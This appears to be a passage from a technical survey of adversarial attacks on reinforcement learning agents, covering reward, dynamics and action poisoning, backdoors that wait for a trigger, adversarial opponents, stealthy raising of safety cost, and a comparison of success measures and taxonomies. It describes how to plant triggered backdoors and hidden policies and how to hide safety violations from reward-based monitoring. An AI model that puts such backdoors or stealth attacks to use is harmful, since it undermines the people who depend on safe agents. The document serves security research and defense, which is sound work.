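Here μ_max is the largest value of μ among the neighbors, and V measures how much better or worse than average it is to start from a given state under π†. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the share of steps on which the agent departs from π† falls towards zero.

The amount the attacker has to change per step also falls towards zero, provided the attack alters only what follows from unwanted actions. Once the agent follows π†, it rarely takes those actions, so there is almost nothing left to change. If the attack also alters the rewards for target actions, the attacker has to keep changing them for as long as the agent runs. Simulations with a learning agent confirmed both patterns.

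This attacker has to know the environment's rewards and dynamics completely, and the environment must have few enough states to list, which rules out Atari games. With 100 states, calculating the attack took 0.8 seconds for rewards and 157 seconds for the most general attack on the dynamics. The attacker doesn't need to know how the agent learns. The policy induction attacker does, but can practice on a game instead of knowing the environment completely.

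### Changing the agent's actions

In action poisoning, the attacker intercepts the agent's action and sends a different one to the environment. The agent doesn't notice, and attributes what happens next to the action it chose. In *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Lai (2021) measured the size of an attack by the number of actions changed.

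A simple way to plant a policy is to swap the target action with the best one, so that whenever the agent picks either, the attacker substitutes the other. The target action then appears to earn the best rewards, and the agent learns to choose it. But the attacker must keep swapping at nearly every step, and the agent still collects the best rewards because the environment keeps receiving the best action.

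Liu and Lai's better attack leaves target actions alone. When the agent picks anything else, the attacker substitutes the worst action with probability α and the target action otherwise. (This α is unrelated to the one above.) Every alternative then looks worse than the target action. If the agent's expected regret over T steps is at most R(T), the expected number of changed actions is at most

R(T) / (α Δ)

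where Δ is the smallest gap, over all states and steps, between the value of the target policy and the value of the worst action. With a regret of 1,000, α = 1 and Δ = 0.5, the attacker expects to change no more than 2,000 actions, however long the training.

The formula requires Δ to be above zero, so the target can't be the worst policy. If it were, the attacker would have nothing worse to substitute, and could plant it only by interfering with target actions as well. This condition rules out policies like the one in the Pong experiment, which was meant to lose as often as possible.

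Attacks on observations don't have the same restriction. An attacker who turned every Pong screen upside down during training could produce an agent that wins on upside-down screens and loses on normal ones. Such an agent would do well throughout training, whereas Behzadan and Munir's agent lost. Inverting the screen is also a far larger change than their perturbation limit was meant to allow.

Liu and Lai also designed a black-box attack, in which the attacker starts with no knowledge of the environment or the learning algorithm and estimates the worst actions by watching. The bound on its cost has an extra term for this exploration:

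307 · S · A · H⁴ · log(2SAT/p) / Δ²

S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode, and p sets the probability that the bound fails. The test environment had ten states, five actions and ten-step episodes, and the attack was run for a total of 10 billion steps. Average rewards ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, so Δ was at most 0.6. The extra term alone comes to more than 12 billion changed actions, which exceeds the number of steps, so the bound puts no useful limit on the number of changed actions here. In the experiment, that number was much lower and grew only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

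*Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to continuous actions. An agent is unlikely to learn one exact steering angle, so the attacker accepts any action within a set distance of the target. To find bad actions to substitute for the agent's own, the attacker repeatedly divides the range of actions in half and concentrates on the parts that seem to yield the least reward. The paper reports promising results against the deep learning algorithms PPO, TD3 and DDPG. However, the bound on how much the attacker must interfere still assumes that the agent's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, which generally hasn't been proved for deep agents.

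The methods count their budgets in different units:

| Attack | What the attacker needs to know | What the budget counts | What the theory guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy induction (Behzadan and Munir) | The agent's reward function and learning algorithm | Size of the perturbation in each observation | Nothing |
| Reward poisoning (Rakhsha and colleagues) | The whole environment | Size of the changes to rewards | Works for any target policy |
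| Dynamics poisoning (Rakhsha and colleagues) | The whole environment | Size of the changes to transition probabilities | Works if the environment meets certain conditions |
| Black-box action poisoning (Liu and Lai) | Only the states, actions and rewards it observes | Number of changed actions | Works unless the target is the worst policy |
| Continuous action poisoning (Luo and colleagues) | Only the states, actions and rewards it observes | Number of changed actions | Works for a range of target actions, with a similar exclusion |

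Small budgets in different rows can't be compared, because changing one action may send a car off the road, while changing one reward affects only what the agent learns. For agents that learn by trial and error, all the guarantees depend on the agent's regret, so an agent that learns poorly may also fail to learn the attacker's policy.

### Policies that wait for a trigger

A planted policy that is always active is easy to notice if it makes the agent play badly. A backdoor attack instead trains the agent to behave normally until it observes a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of the screen, and then to do what the attacker wants. TrojDRL, an early example, adds the trigger to some training observations and changes the corresponding rewards. The agent can then learn that a certain action is rewarded when the patch is present, without changing how it plays otherwise.

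Researchers test a backdoored agent with and without the trigger. If it plays normally without the trigger, it didn't fail to learn the game, a possibility the Pong experiment couldn't rule out. If it then takes the attacker's chosen action when the trigger is present, it must have learned to associate the trigger with that action.

Later attacks tried to poison less of the training data. According to *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), BadRL ranks states by their influence on training and poisons only the top-ranked ones, which takes significantly fewer poisoned samples. In SleeperNets (2024), the attacker waits until an episode ends, then chooses which states and rewards to change before the agent learns from them. This attacker can see how the whole episode turned out, while the policy induction attacker had to perturb each screen before the agent saw it.

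*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* also tests backdoors on a physical robot, the small wheeled TurtleBot3. A real attacker may be able to alter only some of a robot's inputs, so the trigger has to work while the other inputs stay unchanged. The attack places its triggers when the choice of action matters most, and it outperformed earlier backdoors on the robot.

The trigger can take other forms. *TooBadRL* (2025) optimizes it to make the backdoor more effective. According to *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), the trigger in BackdooRL (2021) is a sequence of moves by an opponent in a two-player game, so the attacker can activate the backdoor just by making those moves.

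Some backdoors don't require poisoned training data. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) introduces two such attacks and tests them on six Atari games. TrojanentRL tampers with the software component that stores the agent's recent experience. InfrectroRL edits the weights of a trained agent, using no data and no further training. InfrectroRL's theoretical guarantee of evasiveness concerns how the agent behaves when the trigger is absent, whereas Rakhsha and colleagues' guarantees concern whether the agent adopts the attacker's policy.

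An owner who inspects only the training process would miss a backdoor added to the weights afterwards. *Plan2Cleanse* and *BehaviorGuard* (2026) propose defenses that work while the finished agent is running.

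## What counted as a successful attack?

Researchers who gave attackers different goals also needed different ways to measure success. The table compares six measures that they have used.

| Measure | What it shows | What it leaves out | Goal it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions changed | How well the perturbations control the network | How much each wrong action costs | Forcing chosen actions |
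| Mean return | Average damage per episode | Rare disasters, and what the agent did instead of its task | Reward degradation |
| Lowest attack rate that matches a uniform attack | How many attacks good timing saves | The size of each perturbation, and how strong the uniform attack was | Reward degradation with a limited attack count |
| Arrival near a target state | Whether the agent ended up where the attacker wanted | The route, and how often the agent would have arrived anyway | Reaching a chosen state |
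| Accumulated attacker reward | How well the agent served the attacker's goal over time | How much of that reward it would have earned without an attack | Pursuing a chosen reward |
| Time until training diverges | How soon an attack affects learning | Whether the agent recovers, and what it learns | Disrupting training |

The third measure compares a timed attack with an attack at every step. If attacking at every step only halves the agent's score, the timed attack only has to halve it too to count as successful.

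Behzadan and Munir used the last measure to give a DQN agent a vulnerability score of 1/12. They defined vulnerability as 1 divided by the lowest cost at which an attacker can do the greatest possible damage. By the same definition, an electricity grid scored 1/3 and a terrorist organization 1/4. Ranking the three scores would be meaningless because the costs are in different units: 12 epochs of training, 3 disconnected power lines and 4 people removed from the organization. The DQN score also doesn't fit the definition, because 12 epochs was when the damage began, not when it was greatest.

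### One rule with several success figures

Figures for the same attack can also differ widely. Lin and colleagues reported that their preference-gap rule needed about 25% of steps, but in Sun and colleagues' later comparison it needed 6 steps on Pong and 5 on Breakout.

The 25% is a share of whole episodes, but the 5 or 6 steps probably cover only the loss of one point or one life. A game of Pong ends when one player reaches 21 points, so at 6 attacked steps per point, a complete defeat would take about 126 attacked steps, or 10% of a 1,250-step episode.

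Sun and colleagues nevertheless compared their one or two steps with the 25%, and wrote that both figures were for the same tasks. Lin and colleagues had tested Pong, but not Breakout or TORCS.

The perturbations also differed, because only Lin and colleagues stated a limit on their size. The quality of the agent matters too, because a better agent can lose more points. A Pong agent that normally scores 21 can drop by 42 points, but one that normally scores −10 can drop by only 11.

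### The same average with different damage

Suppose an agent gets a return of 100 points in every episode without an attack. Attack A lowers the return by 5 points in every episode. Attack B has no effect in 95% of episodes and reduces the return to 0 in the other 5%.

| Statistic | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 95 | 95 |
| Median return | 95 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 21.8 |
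| Mean of the worst 5% of episodes | 95 | 0 |
| Episodes with a return below 50 | 0% | 5% |

The mean doesn't distinguish the two attacks, and the median makes B look harmless. The standard deviation shows that B's results vary, but only the last two rows show that a few disasters cause all the variation. In a video game the two attacks may be equally bad, but if a return of 0 means that a car has crashed, B is much worse.

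A short test can easily miss attack B. Huang and colleagues averaged each of their results over ten episodes, and B causes no failures in 60% of tests of that length. A tester needs 59 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

### Searching for rare failures

Real failures can be far rarer than 5%. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of safe driving. The company would have to test its car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that it is worth selling.

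Their own tester chooses an episode's starting conditions, only from those the environment could produce anyway, and doesn't perturb observations. In a driving task, it chooses the shape of the track, and a failure is any collision with a wall. In a humanoid task, it chooses the robot's starting posture, and a failure is a fall.

To choose well, the tester needs a network f that predicts the probability of failure from the starting conditions. A good agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so Uesato and colleagues trained f on data from earlier in the agent's training, when failures were common. The tester then draws a batch of random starting conditions, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails.

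Finding a failure doesn't reveal how often failures happen. If the tester picks dangerous tracks 20 times as often as they normally occur, each crash on them should count as only a twentieth of a crash. With n test episodes, the estimated failure rate is

P̂ = (1/n) Σₜ [p(xₜ)/q(xₜ)] · Cₜ

where Cₜ is 1 if the agent fails and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the normal probability of starting condition x, and q(x) is the probability with which the tester picks it. The estimate is correct on average as long as the tester sometimes picks every condition that can cause a failure. It varies least when q is proportional to p√f and f is accurate.

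| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find a failure by random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find a failure with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate by random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents. The last two are for estimates that fall within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. The humanoid agent had trained for about 300,000 episodes, so random testing could take longer than training and still find nothing. On average, random testing would have taken 77 hours to find a failure, compared with 6 minutes for the guided search, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

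Rare failures also make it hard to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, and 36 had never failed after 500,000 episodes of random testing. Using the guided estimates, they chose a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

The method relies on the finished agent failing in much the same situations as its earlier versions. If the agent has developed a new weakness, the predictor may steer the tester away from it.

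### How many wrong actions an agent can survive

An attack on observations can fail because the perturbation doesn't change the agent's action, or because the new action does no harm. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, wanted to measure the effect of wrong actions alone. They assumed that the attacker can always make the agent take its lowest-valued action, and defined three quantities:

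- Adversarial regret is the return without an attack minus the return under attack.
- Resilience is the smallest number of perturbations that causes the largest possible regret.
- Robustness is the largest regret that an attacker can cause with a fixed number of perturbations. (A larger number therefore means a less robust agent.)

The victim agents played CartPole, which gives one point for every step the pole stays upright, up to 500 points. The attacker was a DQN agent that chose when to interfere. It lost 1 point for each perturbation and received 500 minus the victim's score at the end of the episode. PPO2 in the table is a version of PPO.

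| Victim | Perturbations used, no limit | Regret, no limit | Regret with at most 5 perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 6.95 | 491 | 462.5 |
| PPO2 | 7.72 | 490 | 268.2 |
| A2C | 8.71 | 488 | 224 |

The three agents seem about equally resilient in the first column, but with only five perturbations the DQN agent lost twice as much as the A2C agent, so both measures are needed.

The attack rate also depends heavily on the episode length used to calculate it. The 6.95 perturbations are 1.4% of a full 500-step episode. But a regret of 491 means the pole fell after about nine steps, so the attacker interfered at nearly 80% of the steps that took place.

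Most of the perturbations came at the start of episodes, which makes sense when the attacker gains by ending the episode early. Behzadan and Hsu thought this contradicted Lin and colleagues, whom they took to assume that the best attacks come near the end. But Lin and colleagues' rule is to attack whenever the preference gap is large, whether early or late in the episode.

Behzadan and Hsu call their resilience figures a loose lower bound, since real attackers can't always cause the action they want. But an attacker that hasn't learned the best plan uses more perturbations than it needs, which makes the victim look more resilient than it is. The ranking also comes from a single easy task, and the PPO2 agent had trained for ten times as many steps as the DQN agent. The survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) still describes a reusable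 benchmark for resilience and robustness as an unmet need.

### Winning against the agent

In a two-player game, an attacker can succeed by beating the agent. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, studied attackers who control the agent's opponent and can change what the agent observes only by moving the opponent's body.

The victims were simulated robots that had learned by playing against earlier versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps. Gleave and colleagues kept each victim fixed and, without needing its weights, trained an opponent against it with PPO for 20 million steps. The opponent received a positive reward for winning and a negative reward for losing or drawing.

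In a game called You Shall Not Pass, the victim has to run past a blocker to a finish line. A normal blocker won 47% of games, while the adversarial one won 86% even though it lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up.

An adversary can win by blocking well or by confusing the victim, and its win rate doesn't distinguish between the two. Gleave and colleagues tested which was happening by fixing the victim's observation of its opponent at a typical starting position, so the victim couldn't see what the opponent was doing. A normal blocker then won more often than before, in 78% of games, while the adversary won at most 1%. The adversary had therefore been winning through what the victim observed.

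Opponents that moved at random or not at all served as baselines, to check whether any strange behavior would be enough to win. They won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo wrestling, but 30% to 50% in a penalty shootout, so a high win rate in the shootout is weaker evidence of a successful attack.

The rules for winning also affect the result. In the original sumo game, a robot that fell before its opponent touched it got a draw. Gleave and colleagues counted this as a loss, so that an adversary would get credit for making its victim fall without contact.

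Training the victim further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate in You Shall Not Pass to about 10%. But when Gleave and colleagues trained new adversaries against the retrained victims, these won at least as often as the first one had originally, using a different method: tripping the victim. A low win rate for one known adversary is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe from others.

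### Safety violations that the reward doesn't show

Some agents learn to earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost within a limit. The cost might be the number of steps at which a car exceeds the speed limit. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) proves that if exceeding the cost limit would earn more reward, the best permitted policy goes right up to it. The paper introduces an attacker that perturbs observations to maximize the agent's reward, which pushes the cost over the limit. If the attack were judged by mean return, it would appear to help the agent.

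Newer evaluations report return and safety cost separately. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, the strongest attack lowered a simulated car's average return from 256.5 to 246.7. It also raised the car's safety cost from 0.01 to 11.93 per episode, which someone monitoring only the return would have missed.

Total safety cost can also mislead, because an episode that ends early has fewer steps on which to break a rule. In a task where a drone flies in circles, raising the per-step budget from 0.01 to 0.20 increased the cost per step from 0.092 to 0.264 and the share of episodes that ended early from 4% to 94%, but the total cost per episode fell at the larger budgets. For example, 100 steps at the higher rate give a total cost of about 26, compared with about 28 for a full 300 steps at the lower rate. The paper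 therefore reports return, total cost, violations per step and early endings together.

In a test with a real wheeled robot, the researchers handled early endings differently. They divided the driving into 300-step segments, and if the robot left the track, they counted all the remaining steps as violations. On average, violations made up 65.2% of steps under attack, 8.0% with random noise and 9.0% with no attack. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 attacked segments and in none of the others.

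*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) formally defines two conditions for attacks on teams of agents. An attack is effective if it raises the team's safety cost by any amount. It is stealthy if it lowers the reward by no more than a set tolerance, which was zero in the experiments.

Their MinMax attack perturbs the observations of only some of the agents. It first chooses harmful actions for them on the assumption that their teammates will do what they can to limit the damage:

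maximise over a_M, minimise over v: Q(s, a_M, a_U + v)

Here a_M denotes the attacked agents' actions, a_U their teammates' normal actions, and v a limited correction by the teammates. In the version shown below, Q is the expected safety cost. The attacker then looks for perturbations that cause a_M.

The table shows results for a simulated robot hand controlled by six agents, three of them under attack. MACPO and MAPPO-Lag are algorithms for training teams of agents with safety limits.

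| Team | Attack | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | None | 526.3 | 66.1 |
| MACPO | Random noise | 497.4 ± 55.1 | 128.8 ± 45.9 |
| MACPO | MinMax | 537.6 ± 67.2 | 129.8 ± 41.5 |
| MAPPO-Lag | None | 618.7 | 0.0 |
| MAPPO-Lag | Random noise | 597.4 ± 46.5 | 0.0 |
| MAPPO-Lag | Earlier cost-raising attack | 623.5 ± 41.0 | 18.6 ± 9.3 |
| MAPPO-Lag | MinMax | 626.6 ± 37.3 | 21.4 ± 9.6 |

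Against the MACPO team, random noise raised the safety cost as much as MinMax did, but only noise lowered the reward. Against the MAPPO-Lag team, noise had no effect, while MinMax raised the cost substantially. Zhu and colleagues report that MinMax outperformed the earlier attack by about 15%, a small margin compared with the spread of the results.

*Keep on Going* (2025) trains humanoid robots against an attacker that is rewarded for causing safety failures as well as for lowering the robot's expected return. The paper argues that an attacker whose reward is only the negative of the robot's doesn't keep getting stronger as the two train together, so the robot learns to resist a weak opponent.

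### What a comparable report includes

Readers need at least five pieces of information to compare one attack with another:

- The return without an attack. In another drone task in the demonstration-guided experiments, the agent's return rose from 829 to 964 as the perturbations grew, which sounds like an improvement. Without an attack it was about 1,137.
- The effect of random noise of the same size. In that task, with a budget of 0.10, the attack raised the safety cost from 0 to 65.6. Uniform random noise raised it to 128.8 in a shorter test.
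- The spread across agents trained from different random seeds. Gleave and colleagues attacked three sumo wrestlers that differed only in this way. One fell over in 88% of games, while the adversaries trained against the other two won 62% and 45%. A test on any one of the three would have given a misleading picture.
- The full budget, including the norm, the number of attacked steps and the units. The demonstration-guided attack used budgets of 0.003 to 0.007 for the car and up to 0.20 in other tasks. These limits apply to raw sensor readings, so they don't show which perturbation was larger relative to the normal range of the readings.
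- What the attacker knew. On the wheeled robot, an attack that tries to change the agent's actions as much as possible produced a cost of 83.9% with access to the victim's gradients and 34.7% without it. For the demonstration-guided attack, the figures were 81.9% and 65.2%. With access the two attacks were about equally strong, and only the test without it separated them.

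## How did classifications of attacks take up these distinctions?

Surveys sort the same attacks on agents in different ways. Most record which part of the system the attacker alters and how much the attacker knows. Few have a category for when the attacker interferes, and surveys differ in how they classify goals.

### One more application of image attacks

Yuan and colleagues built their 2017 survey around image classifiers. It discusses agents in a chapter on applications, alongside face recognition, object detection and malware detection. The three short paragraphs on agents cover two papers, one by Huang and colleagues and one by Kos and Song.

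A summary table describes both attacks in terms meant for images. It classifies both as "non-targeted" and as "individual", meaning each input gets its own perturbation. The column for whether an attack causes false positives or false negatives has no entry for either paper.

Under "attack frequency", both are "one-time" attacks, meaning that each perturbation is computed in a single round of optimization. Attacks that use more rounds are "iterative". Huang and colleagues' attack therefore counts as one-time even though they attacked at every step. An attacker who altered 1,250 frames with the fast gradient sign method would also be making one-time attacks, while one who used a hundred rounds to optimize a perturbation for a single frame would be making an iterative one. The classification covers Kos and Song's finding that perturbing a fraction of the frames can be enough in one sentence,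 and has no category for it.

The survey covers only attacks on trained models, so it excludes policy induction. By its definitions, Lin and colleagues' enchanting attack would be targeted and iterative, just like an attack that makes a classifier label a 3 as an 8. The classification would not show that the enchanting attack's target is a state many steps away.

Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Security Matters*, also judged an attack by whether it changed the label of a single input, but noted that earlier security researchers had a broader view. For example, two altered spam emails may both get past a filter, but one may still serve the spammer's purpose while the other has lost too much of its original content to do so. The idea of judging an attack by its consequences therefore predates research on attacking agents.

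### Categories made for agents

Behzadan and Munir's 2018 survey, *The Faults in Our Pi Stars*, starts from three properties an attacker might violate. Confidentiality means keeping the agent's policy, reward function and training method secret. Integrity means the agent learns and acts as its designer intended, and availability means it can train or act when needed. The survey also lists the parts of the system an attacker could tamper with: the environment, the sensors, the reward signal, the stored experience and the actuators that carry out actions.

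Classifications of attacks separated knowledge of the agent from knowledge of the environment. The usual terms "white-box" and "black-box" describe only what the attacker knows about the agent. An attacker who also knows the rules of Pong and sees everything the agent does can predict later states and plan a sequence of perturbations. If the attacker sees only some of the agent's actions, such planning may be impossible.

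Their budget also has two parts. The attacker may alter at most B_p pixels in a step, and at most one frame in every B_f. With B_f = 10, an attacker could alter 125 frames in a 1,250-step episode, which matches Kos and Song's schedule of every tenth frame. If the limit applies to every stretch of ten frames, it also prevents attacks on several frames in a row, which a rule based on the preference gap might produce.

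Behzadan and Munir's table of published attacks mostly omits these distinctions. It sorts attacks only by phase (training or test), the attacker's knowledge of the agent, and the part of the system under attack. The uniform and enchanting attacks share a cell for white-box attacks on observations at test time, though the uniform attack also appears in the black-box cell. The table lists policy induction as a black-box attack on observations during training. Behzadan and Munir explain the differences in goal and timing only in the text.

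They also list Kos and Song's experiments as attacks on training, while Yuan and colleagues included them in a survey limited to finished models. The agent could already play well when the perturbations began, so the right label depends on whether its weights kept changing. The distinction matters because an agent that is still learning may adapt to an attack.

Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sorted attacks by whether they alter observations, actions or the environment's dynamics. An attacker might alter observations by infecting the software that processes camera images, actions by tampering with the wireless signal to a robot's motors, or dynamics by changing the surface of a road. Within each group, they recorded whether the attacker knows the network's design and weights, whether the attacker can query the network, whether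 the attack can run in real time, whether an attacker could carry it out physically, and whether it is "independent" or "sequential".

Xiao and colleagues call an attack sequential if it uses information from earlier frames to compute a perturbation for later ones, which saves time. For example, an attacker without access to the weights can estimate the gradient by querying the network twice for each number in the input. This takes 56,448 queries for a standard Atari observation, and they mark the method as too slow for real time. The sequential version is fast enough because it computes a perturbation from a few frames and then reuses it.

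The label "independent" describes how the attacker computes a perturbation and doesn't show whether the attacker has a long-term goal. One of the paper's own attacks trains a network to minimise the agent's discounted return over the episode. The paper labels this attack independent because it computes each perturbation from the current observation.

Xiao and colleagues objected that Huang and colleagues' attack had no clear malicious goal, but their own taxonomy has no category for goals. It doesn't separate training from testing either, so it lists policy induction as a black-box attack on observations. They describe policy induction as training another DQN to minimise the agent's return, and leave out its aim of making the agent learn the attacker's policy.

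### Categories for choosing a defense

In *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2021) complained that earlier classifications didn't help designers choose a defense. They sorted more than 50 papers on attacks and defenses, recording facts about the victim as well as the attacker so that designers could match a system to the threats it faces. For instance, an attack during training can take effect sooner if the agent updates its policy after every interaction, and an attacker can corrupt an agent's model of its environment only if the agent learns one.

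Their list of goals fits agents much better than the labels "targeted" and "non-targeted" do. At test time, an attacker may want to bring about a chosen state, minimise the return, or copy the agent's policy. During training, an attacker may want the agent to learn a chosen policy, learn it only for certain situations, learn a backdoor, or fail to learn its task.

Two of their driving examples show why the goal matters to a defender. In one, a car behaves strangely at a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it. In the other, it does so whenever it encounters a yellow car. Someone has to put the sticker there, so a check on the car's inputs might catch it. But yellow cars are part of normal traffic, so the same check would find nothing unusual, and the defender would have to find the tampered training data or test how the car behaves around yellow cars.

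Behzadan and Munir count planted policies as a violation of integrity, but Demontis and colleagues count them as a violation of availability, because the agent can no longer do its job. Demontis and colleagues count an attack as a violation of integrity only if it leaves the agent's behavior on unaltered inputs unchanged. Their label is easier to apply to the Pong experiment. It remains unclear whether the agent there learned to lose or just failed to learn, but both outcomes violate availability.

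They also record whether an attack is sequential, by which they mean that it depends on the current or previous state. They explain that such attacks are harder because the attacker has to know or predict the states that come before the chosen moment. The entry is only a yes or no, so it doesn't show how many steps the attacker alters or how the attacker chooses them.

### The surveys of 2024 and 2025

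The 2024 survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* refers readers to NIST and its European counterpart ETSI for general terminology but has its own taxonomy of attacks on agents. It sorts attacks by what they alter, their objective, the attacker's knowledge and how they compute perturbations, but not by timing.

The survey divides objectives into short-term ones, which aim to change the agent's immediate decision, and long-term ones, which aim to lower its return or raise a reward of the attacker's own. It gives leading the agent to a target state as an example of a long-term objective, yet it lists the enchanting attack as short-term and describes it as steering the agent toward "the worst state". Lin and colleagues' attacker chooses the target state, which needn't be bad for the agent's score.

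The enchanting attack is hard to classify because it has two parts, a plan many steps ahead and an ordinary targeted perturbation that causes the next action. The survey puts PA-AD, another two-part attack, in the long-term group. In PA-AD, a network learns which way to push the agent's policy, and a gradient method finds the perturbation. Both attacks plan beyond the next action, though PA-AD learns its plan and the enchanting attack searches for one.

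The survey also estimates how much computation each attack needs, which is useful for anyone who wants to use the attacks in training. By its estimate, the enchanting attack needs two forward passes and one backward pass through a network once the attacker has trained a prediction model. But Lin and colleagues' planner tries about 10,000 action sequences at each step. They also computed perturbations with Carlini and Wagner's method, which the same survey estimates to need thousands of backward passes or more.

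Classifications give policy induction little recognition as a separate attack. The survey cites Behzadan and Munir's 2017 paper and Huang and colleagues' paper as untargeted uses of image attacks, although the policy induction attacker chooses a target action at every step.

The 2025 survey by Wu and colleagues divides attacks into those on the state space, the action space, the reward function and the model. The groups overlap, because Wu and colleagues list changing the reward function as a way to manipulate the environment, which is part of the state-space group, although rewards have their own group. They also write that attacks on observations generally start with an adversarial policy and a replica of the victim. That fits policy induction, but a white-box uniform attack needs neither.

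The surveys also classify attacks on actions differently. Wu and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues put them in a separate class. The 2024 survey counts them as changes to the environment's dynamics because, to the agent, its chosen action seems to have had an unexpected effect. That grouping makes sense for training robust agents, but someone securing a robot would want to know whether to protect the motor commands or the surroundings.

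The table compares how the six classifications treat the three attacks. Entries in parentheses apply a survey's definitions to the attack.

| Classification | Uniform attack | Enchanting attack | Policy induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Non-targeted, one-time | (Targeted, iterative) | Out of scope |
| Behzadan and Munir | Test time, white-box and black-box | Test time, white-box | Training time, black-box |
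| Xiao and colleagues | Observations, independent | (Observations, too slow for real time) | (Observations, black-box) |
| Demontis and colleagues | (Integrity, minimise return) | (Integrity, reach a target state) | (Availability, learn a target policy) |
| The 2024 survey | Observations, short-term, untargeted | Observations, short-term, toward the worst state | Same as the uniform attack |
| Wu and colleagues | (State space) | (State space) | (State space) |

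Only Demontis and colleagues' categories give each of the three attacks a different goal.

### Do attacks on agents need their own classes?

One view is that these are ordinary evasion and poisoning attacks with a different loss. Under NIST's division, the uniform and enchanting attacks can be classed as evasion, and policy induction as poisoning. Demontis and colleagues describe the attack strategies used on agents as a subset of those proposed against machine learning in general. In the 2024 survey, the basic gradient formula for attacking an agent is the classifier formula with a policy in place of the classifier. Behzadan and Munir had expected DQN policies to be vulnerable because they have essentially the same structure and function as deep classifiers.

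This is a fair description of how an attacker computes one perturbation, but over an episode the loss also depends on how the environment responds and what the attacker does later. Behzadan and Munir point out that supervised learning can be written as a special case of reinforcement learning, but not the other way round. Labeling a picture is then a one-step episode, so the attacker has no timing to choose, the total budget equals the per-step budget, and the return is the immediate reward. Classifier taxonomies could therefore leave out these distinctions without losing anything, although in longer episodes they can change what an attacker is able to do.

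Qiaoben and colleagues, whose classification Wu and colleagues summarize, divided attacks into untargeted attacks at every step, untargeted attacks at selected steps, and targeted attacks. In their grid worlds, the attacker was more powerful when it could skip steps, and also when it could choose which wrong action the agent took. All three kinds are evasion attacks, so the label "evasion" doesn't distinguish them.

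The differences also matter for defense. In Yamabe and colleagues' tests, adversarial training didn't handle both reward-lowering attacks and attacks that impose a chosen behavior, even though both count as evasion.

For poisoning, Behzadan and Munir argue that defenses for agents must be fundamentally different from those for classifiers. A classifier's defender can look for shifts in the training data, but an agent's data shift anyway as it explores. They describe an alternative by Havens and colleagues, in which a master agent compares the return it expected from an action with the return it observed, and switches to another learned sub-policy if the two differ too much. This made PPO agents more resistant to attacks on some of the observations during training. The result shows that a defense can use information that a classifier doesn't have, but not that checking for data shifts is useless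 for agents.

Their argument about random actions is weaker. They say that attacks are harder to spot in an agent that chooses some actions at random, because an odd action may be due to chance. But a detector can compare action probabilities rather than actions, as the one by Lin, Liu and colleagues does. Behzadan and Munir report that it caught 60% to 100% of attacks on DQN agents, but these agents choose their actions deterministically, so the result doesn't test the argument directly.

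The evidence supports keeping evasion and poisoning as broad classes, since defenders can use them to decide whether to protect the trained agent's inputs or its training. It also supports recording the attacker's goal, schedule, budget per episode and knowledge of the environment separately for each attack. The enchanting attack would fit these separate entries better than a single branch of a taxonomy, because its goal is many steps away while each perturbation targets only the next action.
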